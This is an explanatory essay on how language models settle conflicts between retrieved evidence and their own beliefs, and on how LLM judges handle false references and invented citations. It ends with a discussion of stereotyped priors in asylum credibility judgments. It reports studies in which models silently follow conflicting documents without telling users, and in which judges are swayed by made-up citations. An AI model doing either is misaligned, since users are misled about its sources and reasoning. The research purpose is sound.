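Chatbots can also invent support for a story. *CANDY* (2025), a test of fact-checking in Chinese, found that 30% of models' replies about breaking social news contained stock claims, such as wide coverage of the event by the BBC and the Chinese broadcaster CCTV. On average, less than 30% of replies mentioned the model's knowledge cutoff. The replies that mentioned the BBC, like Perplexity's mention of "credible reporting", described provenance that the chatbot had apparently not looked up.

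### When a retrieved page contradicts the model

Searching only partly solves the problem, because the model still has to decide what to do when a page contradicts what it already believes. In the best-known early test, *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and dates, first with no document and then with one that contained the answer. They also altered the answer in the document by varying amounts, multiplying some numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and replacing names with similar or absurd ones.

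One test question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults, which is 30 mg according to the reference used in the test. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. With a document, it accepted the original figure of 30 mg and also 45 mg, but it answered 20 mg when the researchers changed the figure to 300 mg or 3 mg.

That pattern held in general. A model adopted a document's answer less often when that answer was further from its own, and when it had given its own answer a high probability. Both tendencies are reasonable, since a tenfold error in a dose is easier to recognise than a small one. But a model with these tendencies can still accept false values that look normal. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. When only the document was right, both followed it about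 90% of the time.

Later studies support the finding about plausibility more clearly than the one about confidence. In *Task Matters* (2025), models again relied more on memory as the supplied text became less plausible. This hurt their performance when the task was to answer from the text, and GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points on such a task when the text contradicted its memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that certainty made little difference for four of five models, which followed a single document at least 94% of the time even when they were most certain of their own knowledge.

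*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, and also looked at what they told the user. The five models resisted overtly false documents, but on every other dataset they usually followed the document. The most common pattern was silent adoption, in which the model followed a conflicting document without mentioning the conflict, even in its reasoning. Gemini and the two open-weight models often mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer. The dataset of psychology questions, where errors were hardest to spot, misled the models most and produced the fewest warnings to the user.

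These studies mostly used questions with a specific answer, which a model can copy from the document. Giving a verdict on a claim seems to be harder. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for a verdict several times without evidence, and counted a model as confident if it gave the same verdict every time. They then showed it misleading evidence if its verdict had been right, and accurate evidence if it had been wrong. A separate test used true reports that the models had at first called false, about events after all the models' cutoffs. The table gives the results.

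| Model | Stayed right despite misleading evidence (when confident) | Corrected itself given accurate evidence (when confident) | Still wrong about new events given accurate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 41% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 44% | 74% |
| Phi-4 | 49% | 43% | 75% |
| Qwen3 32B | 51% | 30% | 11% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 25% | 44% |
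| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 31% | 3% |

The last column recreates the Maduro case with the search already done, and Gemini 2.5 Flash still rejected about three quarters of the true events. Search would therefore not have been enough for some of these models. Llama 3 8B's low figure is less impressive than it looks because every event in that test was true, so a model that agreed with whatever it read would have got everything right. The first column shows that misleading evidence usually changed this model's answer.

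A model's accuracy without evidence was a poor predictor of how it would handle conflicting evidence. Qwen3 32B judged 88% of claims correctly from memory, but its accuracy would have fallen to 45% if every claim it got right had come with misleading evidence. For DeepSeek-V3, the same figures were 64% and 45%. Larger models may do better, since the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 balanced the two kinds of evidence much better than the 8-billion-parameter version.

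Sun and colleagues also propose a way to choose between memory and evidence automatically. They run the model five times without the evidence and five times with it, and record p, the probability that it gives to "true" each time. For each set of runs they calculate:

instability = H(average p) − average H(p)

H is entropy, which is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 when p is 0 or 1. The instability is zero if all five runs give the same probability and rises as they disagree. The system uses the evidence-based verdict unless the verdict from memory is more stable by a margin of about 0.06 to 0.08. Across six models, with equal amounts of correct and incorrect evidence, this method was 57% to 63% accurate, a modest gain over the 50% from always following the evidence. Stability is a weak test because a model can repeat the same mistake, as many did in the second column of the table.

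The same conflict arises when an LLM judge overrides a reference answer, and when a model assesses an outlet based on the content it is supposed to be checking.

### Accuracy with and without search

Studies of fact-checking from memory give mixed results for recent claims. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, without search, on 61,514 claims in 30 languages. The models could answer "true", "false" or "no verdict". GPT-4o was the most accurate, with 73.3% of its verdicts correct, but it gave no verdict on 43% of the claims, so it was correct on only about 42% of the total. Llama 3.1 8B gave no verdict on only 10% of the claims but was less accurate on the rest.

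GPT-4o scored 80.5% on claims that appeared after its cutoff and 72.6% on earlier ones, the opposite of what one would expect, and GPT-3.5 improved even more. Saju and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained the models further after the stated cutoff, that some new claims concern old events, and that the models may have relied on cues such as tone, formality and plausibility. All five models were more accurate on claims phrased as opinions than on claims stated as facts, which fits the explanation that they relied on cues. The share of false claims may also have risen over time, which would raise the score of a model that tends to answer "false".

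*RealFactBench* (2025) found the opposite. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70.1% on claims from before 2024 to 48.7% on claims from after its cutoff. The two studies used different claims, so neither figure can be used to predict how a model will do on next week's news. When a model does well on events it can't have learned about, it is most likely because the false claims in the test resemble older false claims. That kind of resemblance misleads the model when a surprising event is real, as Maduro's capture was.

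DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, compared memory, search and prepared evidence. They asked 15 models to give each claim from PolitiFact one of the site's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or to answer "not enough information". The main comparison covered 6,137 claims. Scores are macro-F1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

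Without search, standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Models designed to reason at length before answering did not consistently do better. Those that improved gained 0.06 on average, and one Gemini model lost 0.03. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35. It did not help the Gemini models, which almost never gave a web address and may not have retrieved anything useful.

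The researchers then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, and GPT-4o's score rose to 0.90. The test doesn't fully support their conclusion that models can reach the right verdict when they have good information, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's rating and the correct summary was among the first six results for 98% of claims. The models mostly had to find the right entry and copy its rating. GPT-4o with search had a similar advantage, as 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's article about the same claim. These are good results for finding existing fact-checks, but they don't show how well a model would judge a claim that nobody has checked.

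Evidence can also make a verifier much less accurate. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, collected accurate evidence for 190 claims in four languages and then altered it. Misleading edits reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the English claims from 80% to 17%. An LLM judge's scores for the quality of the model's reasoning fell more slowly than its accuracy, so a well-argued answer did not guarantee that the evidence was sound.

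Models also sometimes fail to search when they should, and search when they shouldn't. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested models on questions outside their training knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok were right on 84% to 86% of these when they searched. Another model often chose "not enough information" without using the search tool that could have supplied the answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models more accurate on answerable questions but less likely to abstain on unanswerable ones, including questions with a false premise or too little detail. More reasoning made both effects stronger.

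### When to rely on plausibility, search or abstain

Checking a claim for plausibility takes almost no extra work, because the model needs no search or human help. The check can reject impossible claims, such as a gauge log in which the river drops by two kilometres. The models in *ClashEval* that rejected a tenfold overdose also used their prior knowledge well. Plausibility checks give some protection against planted pages too, since an attacker can publish a false document but can't easily change what a model has already learned.

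This protection is useful only if documents are wrong often enough. Wu and colleagues' figures give a rough threshold for cases in which either the document or the model's own answer is right, but not both. GPT-4o would do better than a rule of always copying the document only if the document were wrong in more than about 23% of these cases. For Claude Opus, which was better at rejecting false documents, the threshold is about 14%. The exact thresholds depend on how obvious the errors are, but they suggest that a verifier should usually follow a carefully checked archive and compare each page from the open web with what it already believes.

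A verifier can rely on plausibility alone when a claim conflicts with something that could not have changed since the model's training cutoff, such as arithmetic, a physical limit or a well-documented date, and a mistake would do little harm. Even then, it should report that it checked no source. Plausibility can also help decide which claims to check first, as long as less plausible claims get more checking, not less.

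The verifier should search when the answer could have changed since the model's training cutoff, as with questions about who holds an office or a record, or whether someone is alive. It should also search whenever the claim concerns a particular person or a local event, because training data on these are thin and a verdict from memory will rest largely on how plausible the claim sounds. If a retrieved page contradicts what the model believes, the verifier should show the user both answers and look for an independent report rather than rely on the model's confidence.

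The model should abstain when it can't search, or when the search finds nothing that bears on the claim. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, lets its verifier mark a claim "refuted" only if a statement in the evidence contradicts it. If the evidence doesn't mention the subject, the verdict must be "insufficient". The exception is when a search would almost certainly have found a report if the claim were true, such as a search for news of a president's capture on the morning it happened. A missing notice about Mill Street doesn't qualify, because many councils are slow to update their websites.

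## Grading answers against a supplied reference

In reference-based grading, a judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the candidate matches the reference. The judge doesn't have to decide whether to trust the reference over its own beliefs, as a verifier does when a page contradicts what it believes, because somebody has already made that decision. Suppose the question is when the Mill Street roadworks will start, and the reference answer, copied from the council's notice, is spring. A candidate answer of autumn is wrong, even if the judge thinks autumn is more likely. The reference has authority because of where it came from, so the judge's own view of the facts should not count.

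Developers supply references because LLM judges grade badly on questions they could not have answered themselves. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had analysts label 1,200 model answers to questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance. They then measured how well five judges agreed with the analysts, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. When GPT-4o chose between two answers using its own answer as the reference, kappa was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.14 on the others. With a human-written reference, the figures were 0.86 and 0.80.

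Many teams use a grading prompt that OpenAI wrote for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Under this prompt, the judge compares each answer with a reference, called the "gold target", and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) still uses a version of it, with the small model gpt-5-nano as the judge. OpenAI's prompt has no instruction for a gold target that looks false.

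### Swapping the reference for a false one

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how judges grade answers when the supplied reference is false. The test used about 1,000 questions from each of three collections: NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (science). It also used 452 questions from FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. For each question, the researchers replaced the reference with a false one and wrote two candidate answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the false one. The 13 judges were three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models.

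One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan, and the false one is Bing Russell, an American actor. Pairing each reference with each candidate answer gives four items.

| Reference | Candidate's answer | Grade the judge should give |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |
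| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |

The last item should be easy, since the two names are identical. But GPT-4o, asked to reason before grading, noted that the reference was wrong and the answer should be Shere Khan, and it marked the candidate incorrect.

Accuracy with each kind of reference is the average over its two pairings, and the researchers' main measure is the difference:

accuracy gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

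A judge that only compares the two texts has a gap of zero. The table gives results for the science questions when the false reference was a random answer of the same type (a person for a person, a number for a number) from elsewhere in the collection. The last two columns split the accuracy with false references into its two parts.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, false reference | Accepted the false answer that matched | Rejected the true answer that did not match |
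|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14% | 86% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 15% | 84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30% | 42% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 93% | 24% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99% | 92% |

The last two columns rule out guessing as the explanation for GPT-4o's accuracy of about 50%. It marked about 86% of both kinds of answer incorrect, as if an answer had to both match the reference and be true. When the reference is false, no answer can do both. A judge that graded by the facts alone would have scored zero, and Llama 3.3 70B behaved somewhat like that.

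The two Qwen reasoning models, which Alibaba trained to work through problems at length before answering, made the opposite mistake of accepting many true answers that contradicted the reference. They also accepted nearly all the false answers that matched it, as if either being true or matching the reference were enough. When a reference is surprising, a judge like GPT-4o therefore scores answers too low, while a judge like the small Qwen reasoning model scores them too high.

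Some grading prompts ask for both correctness and agreement with the reference. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) has a judge decide whether an answer is "scientifically correct and equivalent to the reference answer". Both conditions give the same result when the reference is correct, so a developer who tests the prompt only on correct references will not notice the difference.

### Why absurd references did more harm

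Lee and colleagues also had GPT-5 write plausible false references, and kept only those that all 13 judges rated wrong. One says that Iceland is made up of a series of glaciers, where the original reference says volcanoes. GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions fell to 77.1% with plausible references and to 49.8% with random ones. The researchers suggest that random swaps lower accuracy more because they contradict more of the judge's knowledge. For a question about the best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup, the random swap replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who was not a footballer, and the plausible swap replaced him with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann.

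The models in *ClashEval* also resisted absurd values more than plausible ones. This resistance is useful when a document may be wrong, but it is a mistake for a judge whose only task is to compare two answers.

Other results in the study support the link with prior belief. The gap was larger when the false reference named a famous person, such as Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man, than when it named an obscure one. It was smallest for facts that change quickly, where a model's beliefs are likely to be weaker. The gap almost disappeared when the false reference was the judge's own wrong answer.

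That last result also suggests a limit to the explanation. In those cases, the original reference was the one that contradicted the judge's answer, so if the judge simply favored its own answer, it should have been less accurate with the original reference. The near-zero gap suggests that disagreement does little harm unless the judge is confident or the reference looks absurd.

### Whether the limitation is basic

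Lee and colleagues conclude that the failure reflects a "more fundamental limitation of current LLM judges", partly because larger models did no better. On the science questions with random swaps, the gap grew from 42 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to 58 for the 72-billion-parameter version. Changing the prompt did not remove the gap either. GPT-4o, for example, still had one on the same questions.

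| Prompt given to GPT-4o | Gap, random swaps | Gap, plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA prompt | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Same, with an order to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Same, with graded examples that include false references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Same, with reasoning before the grade | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Same, with a majority vote over several rounds of reasoning | 65.4 | 11.8 |
| An older grading prompt from 2023 | 74.3 | 44.0 |

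The instruction to use only the reference helped most with random swaps. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) similarly tells the judge in its prompt not to rely on external knowledge. Such an instruction is worth including, but with GPT-4o more than two thirds of the gap remained. Reasoning reduced the gap for plausible references and increased it for absurd ones, except on PopQA, where it reduced it for both.

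The study's figures for reasoning models count against its conclusion. GPT-5's gap was 2.3 points on the science questions and at most 2.8 on any of the four collections, with either kind of swap. Qwen-3-30B's gap was 49.3 points without reasoning training and 13.8 with it. Size also mattered, since the 4-billion-parameter reasoning version still had a gap of 40 points. The failure is therefore serious in many judges that developers have used, but it does not seem to be inherent in LLM judging. Lee and colleagues did not test gpt-5-nano, and GPT-5's result can't be assumed to apply to it.

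*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) offers evidence on newer judges from a related task. DeepSeek and Kimi models scored sentences that other models had written from supplied facts, some of which were deliberately false. Neither judge penalised sentences it believed false more than human annotators did. This is encouraging, but scoring how faithfully a sentence reports its input differs from grading an answer, and the result can't replace a swapped-reference test of the judge in use.

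### When the reference is wrong

Lee and colleagues count a judge's grade as correct when it follows a false reference, because they are testing whether the judge obeys the grading rule. Someone who wants to know whether a model's answers are true would count the same grade as a mistake. Both views matter because references are often wrong.

Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a widely used test of chatbots, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference answer is 0, with a note that the points lie on a line, but the correct area is 3. The origin of these references was known, but nobody had checked them well enough.

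The researchers then measured how much a bad reference matters. They edited good references to make them subtly wrong, and tried references from unrelated questions. The table gives agreement with the human analysts on questions GPT-4o had answered correctly.

| Reference | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by a human expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and checked by humans | 0.61 |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 0.50 |
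| None | 0.46 |
| Subtly wrong | 0.21 |

A subtly wrong reference was much worse than none because it led judges to reject correct answers, while an unrelated one did no harm. The difference between the human-written references and the checked GPT-4o references was not statistically significant, so whether someone has verified the reference matters more than who wrote it.

Judges sometimes detected that a reference was wrong and graded the answer correctly, but when they accepted a correct answer against a wrong reference, it was mostly by accident. Together with the swap study, this suggests that judges are most likely to overrule an absurd reference, which is rare in a real test and easy for a person to spot. They are more likely to follow a reference with a subtle error, which is the kind of error that real references contain.

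A judge is better placed to dispute a reference when it can see the underlying evidence. In a case from *Locomo-Plus* (2026), a test of models' memory for conversations, the reference dated an event to the Sunday before 25 May 2023. Two human graders marked a model's answer wrong, but the LLM judge marked it correct because the conversation placed the event on a Saturday. Anyone could check the judge's objection against the conversation, whereas GPT-4o's objection to Bing Russell, though true, rested only on memory.

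### Recording an objection without changing the grade

A grading protocol can make use of a judge's objections without letting them affect the score, as long as it asks two separate questions. It could work as follows:

1. Software compares the candidate with the reference and its accepted variants. An exact match counts as correct, and no model is involved.
2. For the remaining answers, a judge decides only whether the candidate means the same as the reference. The prompt warns that the reference may differ from what the judge knows.
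3. In a separate step, a model with access to search says whether the reference looks wrong and cites its evidence. This goes into its own field and does not change the grade.
4. A person checks each objection against the source of the reference. If the reference is wrong, they correct it and regrade every answer to that question.

Existing systems use parts of this design. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* tries exact matching first on its search questions and calls a judge only when that fails. This would prevent the Bing Russell error for short answers, but not for the full sentences that Lee and colleagues used. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses one model to decide whether an answer means the same as a reference, and another to judge from web search results whether the answer is true. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), human graders who were unsure could mark an answer "maybe correct"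 or "maybe incorrect" for later review.

Adding a second judge is less useful for this purpose. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), a second model makes the final decision when the first judge and a check against the accepted answers disagree. This can catch careless grading. But two models trained on similar text may share the belief that conflicts with the reference, so their agreement is weak evidence that the reference is wrong.

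A judge's objections to references should go to a person. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 references are wrong, and that the judge objects to 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the good ones. It raises 18 justified objections and 49 unjustified ones. Letting the judge overrule the references would do more harm than good, but a person who reviews the 67 objections will find 18 of the 20 errors. If the references were as bad as those in MT-Bench, about 92% of the same judge's objections would be justified, and the person should stop and check the whole set.

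### Invented citations

A candidate answer can also include signs of provenance, such as a citation, and judges may credit these without checking whether the source exists. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Justice or Prejudice?* by having judges choose between two answers, then adding an invented citation to one and asking again. In their example, the false statement that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 comes with a page reference to a made-up book on algorithms. Judges sometimes give a different verdict on the same two answers, so the researchers also measured how often asking again without any changes produced the same verdict.

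| Judge | Same verdict on a plain repeat | Same verdict after adding a citation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2 | 90.4% | 77.9% |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% |

The citation had a large effect on ChatGPT and almost none on GPT-4 Turbo. Invented books and quotations influenced the judges more than invented web addresses did, and they are also harder to check.

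More recent models still have the problem. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 500 pairs of answers in which the wrong answer had invented citations and scholarly language and the right answer was plain. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 78.8% of the time, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 71.2% and Google's Gemma 4 26B 51.0%. Adding a warning about the bias to the prompt raised these figures to 90.6%, 82.8% and 74.8%.

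Yin and colleagues do not report how the judges did on the same pairs without citations, so some errors may come from hard questions. The benefit of the warning is also uncertain, because the answer with citations was always wrong and a judge that rejected every cited answer would have scored 100%. A fair test would include correct answers with real citations, to see whether the warning makes judges distrust those too.

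The researchers also asked each judge to review its first decision for bias. For Claude Opus 4.6, this review corrected 28 of 106 errors, while the warning corrected 62. The reviewing model typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still labelled the original judgment unbiased.

Citations seem to matter less when a judge scores one answer at a time. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted academic-style citations into answers that Llama 3.1 8B scored from 1 to 10. The average score rose by only about 0.02 points, whereas negative authority cues lowered it by 0.79. A bias that barely changes a score could still decide a close choice between two answers, which may explain part of the difference from the other studies.

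A bare label can have a similar effect. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that judges most favoured responses attributed to an expert, followed by those attributed to a human, a language model and an unknown author. Labels naming an author's social group can also change grades. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with access to a database confirmed that a program had copied all 200 rows correctly. The judge still failed the program because of a false note that an expert had found fault with it, and the program's score fell from 0.99 without the note to 0.70 with it.

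These citations and author labels only look like provenance, because they name an origin that nobody has documented. A grading system can remove them before the judge sees an answer, and the judge loses no needed information if the only question is whether the answer matches a reference. If source quality is part of the grade, software should check whether each source exists and supports the claim, then pass the results to the judge.

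## When a sense of plausibility is a stereotype

A label on an answer can reveal the author's social group to a judge, just as a surname, accent or photograph can to a human reader. Some claims name a group outright. Readers who know little else about a claim may fall back on what they believe about that group. The result is a group prior, a prior that shifts because of the group a claim is about or the speaker's group.

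Many priors about groups are ordinary knowledge. For example, a report that a 90-year-old has run a marathon needs better evidence than the same report about a 30-year-old. Other priors are stereotypes, and the people who hold them usually take them for common sense.

### Three ways a group enters a verdict

A stereotype is easiest to see when the claim being judged is about a member of a group. *What Assumptions about Human Behaviour Underlie Asylum Judgments?* (Herlihy, Gleeson and Turner, 2010) describes a British immigration judge who did not find it credible that a public prosecutor would swear at a man he did not know, at the man's mother and at Kurds in general. The judge seems to have held a flattering belief about prosecutors, which counted against the man who complained about one. Herlihy and colleagues also describe Thomas Spijkerboer's review of the files of 252 single women who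 sought asylum in the Netherlands. In one case, the decision-maker treated a woman's protest about her missing son as a mother's grief and not as political activity.

Judgments about provenance can also rest on stereotypes, when people judge a source by the group she belongs to. If a news desk has tracked a volunteer's reports from the bridge, it knows how often she was right. Without that record, a desk that trusts her less because of her age or accent is judging her by her identity. This can look like careful attention to sources, although the desk has checked nothing about her.

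In *Narrow prototypes of Asian subgroups in the United States*, 149 participants rated people who said they had been the victim of a hate crime, and they believed East Asians slightly more than South Asians (average ratings of 5.78 and 5.44). They did not think the crime had harmed one group significantly more than the other. The ratings alone can't distinguish a stereotype from a belief about the base rate, since participants may have pictured an East Asian person when they thought of anti-Asian violence, or they may have believed that East Asians suffered more of it.

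A stereotype is hardest to notice when it enters through how a person speaks or behaves, because the verifier need not think about a group at all. *An Empirical Analysis of Credibility Assessment in German Asylum Cases* (Baade and Gölz, 2023) gives several examples. In Hispanic cultures, looking down shows respect for authority, but people in other Western cultures often take it as a sign of lying. The international tribunal for Rwanda noted that Rwandans do not always answer questions directly, especially on sensitive subjects. Some people tell a story by describing their own feelings, while others describe what those around them did. Exact dates also matter more in some places than in others.

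Suppose an official has learned at home that 20% of true accounts and 80% of false ones are vague about dates. A vague account then has a likelihood ratio of 0.25, which lowers the probability that it is true from 0.50 to 0.20. But if 70% of true accounts and 80% of false ones are vague where the applicant comes from, the correct ratio is about 0.88 and the probability should fall only to 0.47. By applying the same rule to everyone, the official greatly underestimates how likely vague accounts from this group are to be true.

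### When a group prior is a stereotype

Psychologists often use "stereotype" for any widely shared belief about a group, true or not. A narrower sense is more useful in verification. A group prior is a stereotype if it is inaccurate, if it comes from a biased record, if nothing can correct it, or if the verifier counts it twice or applies it despite better evidence about the individual.

Accuracy depends on how often claims of this kind are true when people from this group make them, which may have little to do with how honest the group is in general. People also often apply a statistic that is true of one population to cases outside it, as the philosopher Jessie Munton points out in *Beyond Accuracy* (2019).

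A biased record can make an inaccurate prior look well supported. Baade and Gölz describe a Canadian decision-maker, McBean, who rejected all 174 asylum claims he decided in three years, 116 of them for lack of credibility. Anyone who used those decisions as data would conclude that none of the 174 applicants was a genuine refugee, which is almost certainly false. Acceptance rates also vary significantly between German states and between individual officials, so they can't all accurately reflect how many applicants tell the truth.

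Better evidence about an individual can make even an accurate base rate for their group irrelevant. In *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011), the philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler describes what happened to the Black historian John Hope Franklin in 1995, on the evening before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. He was hosting a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. All the club's attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not, so there was no chance that he was one of them, even if most of the Black men in the building worked there.

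A verifier counts a group prior twice if they start from a low probability because of the person's group, then give the person's documents less weight because "people from there all have false papers". Only separate evidence that forged papers are common would justify giving the documents less weight.

A prior goes uncorrected when the verifier never learns the outcome or dismisses every exception as another lie, as the ruler who doubted ice did. Asylum officials, for example, seldom find out whether someone they refused was telling the truth.

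A group prior that passes all five tests is not a stereotype in this sense, but using it can still produce a result that many people find unfair.

### Two claimants with the same documents

Suppose 90% of people with a true claim can produce a certain set of documents, and 10% of people with a false claim can too, so the documents have a likelihood ratio of 9. Two claimants from different groups submit identical sets to an official, who accepts a claim only if the probability that it is true is at least 0.8.

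| | Claimant A | Claimant B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prior odds | 1 | 0.25 |
| Odds after the documents | 9 | 2.25 |
| Probability after the documents | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Decision | Accept | Refuse |

The official refuses B although B's claim is more than twice as likely to be true as false. To reach a probability of 0.8, B needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16, while A needed only 4. If the official also distrusts B's documents because of B's group, and cuts their likelihood ratio from 9 to 3, the probability of B's claim drops to 0.43. This extra drop comes entirely from counting B's group twice.

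Whether the first refusal was a factual mistake depends on where the prior of 0.2 came from. The table shows 1,000 claimants from B's group, all judged with that prior. The official refuses every claimant who has the documents.

| | If half the claims are really true | If a fifth are really true |
|---|---|---|
| True claimants with the documents | 450 | 180 |
| False claimants with the documents | 50 | 80 |
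| Share of documented claims that are true | 90% | 69% |

If half the claims from B's group are true, the prior of 0.2 is wrong. The official turns away 450 honest people to stop 50 dishonest ones, but would have accepted the same mixture from A's group. Correcting the prior would fix this, but that may not happen by itself, because the refusals go into the files and the next official who consults them will find no record of a genuine claim from B's group.

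If only a fifth are true, the official has the facts right. A threshold of 0.8 means that accepting a false claim is four times as bad as refusing a true one, so by that standard stopping 80 false claims is worth refusing 180 true ones. But the official still refuses every honest claimant with that record, even though nothing any of the 180 did sets them apart from the people in A's group whom the official accepts.

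Pretending that B's prior is 0.5 would get the 180 accepted, but the official would then report a probability of 0.90 for claims that are true 69% of the time. It is better to keep the estimate of 0.69 and seek more evidence or reconsider the threshold. One more independent piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise B's probability to 0.82. The threshold may also be wrong for the task, and at 0.5 the official would accept both claimants. A verifier who can neither get more evidence nor change the threshold should at least abstain, since a probability of 0.69 is a poor reason to call a claim false.

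### Can an accurate generalisation be wrong to use?

Philosophers have argued about B's situation for some time, usually with examples from race and gender. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) is the starting point for much of this work. Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. One of her main examples is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. A white jury convicts Tom Robinson, a Black man, of rape, although his accuser's injuries suggest a left-handed attacker and Robinson's left arm is useless.

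Fricker accepts some generalisations about groups, since hearers could hardly judge a stranger's word without them. She reserves "prejudice" for judgments that resist counter-evidence because the hearer is in some way invested in them. An honest mistake is not testimonial injustice on her account. Fricker therefore explains well what is wrong with a prior that nothing can correct, but she has less to say against an official who would readily revise the 0.2 if the figures changed.

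Gendler makes the case for using base rates, though without much enthusiasm. If a society has sorted its members by race into different jobs and neighbourhoods, then race predicts things, and someone who refuses to use that information will make less accurate predictions. Someone who absorbs it has a different problem, because the associations come to mind uninvited and take effort to suppress. Gendler concludes that people who reject their society's racial categories will face one problem or the other. Katherine Puddifoot replied in 2017 that this overstates how useful stereotypes are, since they also distort what people notice and remember about an individual. The woman at the Cosmos Club, for example, did not use the uniforms to tell who worked there.

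Renée Jorgensen Bolinger's *The Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Racial) Generalizations* (2020) shows how one can keep the base rate and still object to the refusal. She separates assigning something a probability from accepting it, which means treating it as settled and no longer planning for the alternative. An official may think it fairly likely that a person from B's group has a false claim, but treating that as settled is harder to justify. Accepting something carries a risk, and when many people rely on the same generalisation, its errors repeatedly affect the same individuals. Sarah Moss and Rima Basu have defended a related view called moral encroachment, on which the moral stakes of a belief affect how much evidence is needed to justify it.

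The usual reply is that accurate statistics are ordinary evidence. Doctors consider ancestry when deciding whom to test for some inherited diseases, and few people think this wrongs the patient. Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that so-called individual evidence also rests on generalisations. B's documents are persuasive only because most people who hold such documents are telling the truth. Georgi Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018), holds that moral stakes do not change what the evidence supports. On this view, if a belief about someone seems morally wrong, either the evidence never supported it or the fault lies elsewhere, such as in what the believer chose to investigate or did afterwards.

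The critics are right that leaving out an accurate base rate gives the wrong probability, and no moral consideration changes 0.69 to 0.90. But this does not defeat Bolinger's argument, because it concerns the threshold, which is separate from the probability. The medical example also differs from B's case, because the doctor uses the group prior to decide who gets a test, whereas the official uses it to decide that B's evidence is not good enough. Both sides could tell the official to look further before refusing. They disagree only when no more evidence is available, and the question then is who should bear the harm from mistakes, which can't be answered with statistics.

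In many settings the dispute over accurate priors never gets that far, because nobody knows the accurate prior. Asylum is the best-documented example.

### Plausibility as an official test

To get asylum, applicants must show a well-founded fear of persecution, for instance because of their religion, politics or membership of a particular social group. They seldom have documents to support their claim, because states that torture people do not give them proof of it. The decision therefore often depends on whether an official believes the applicant's story.

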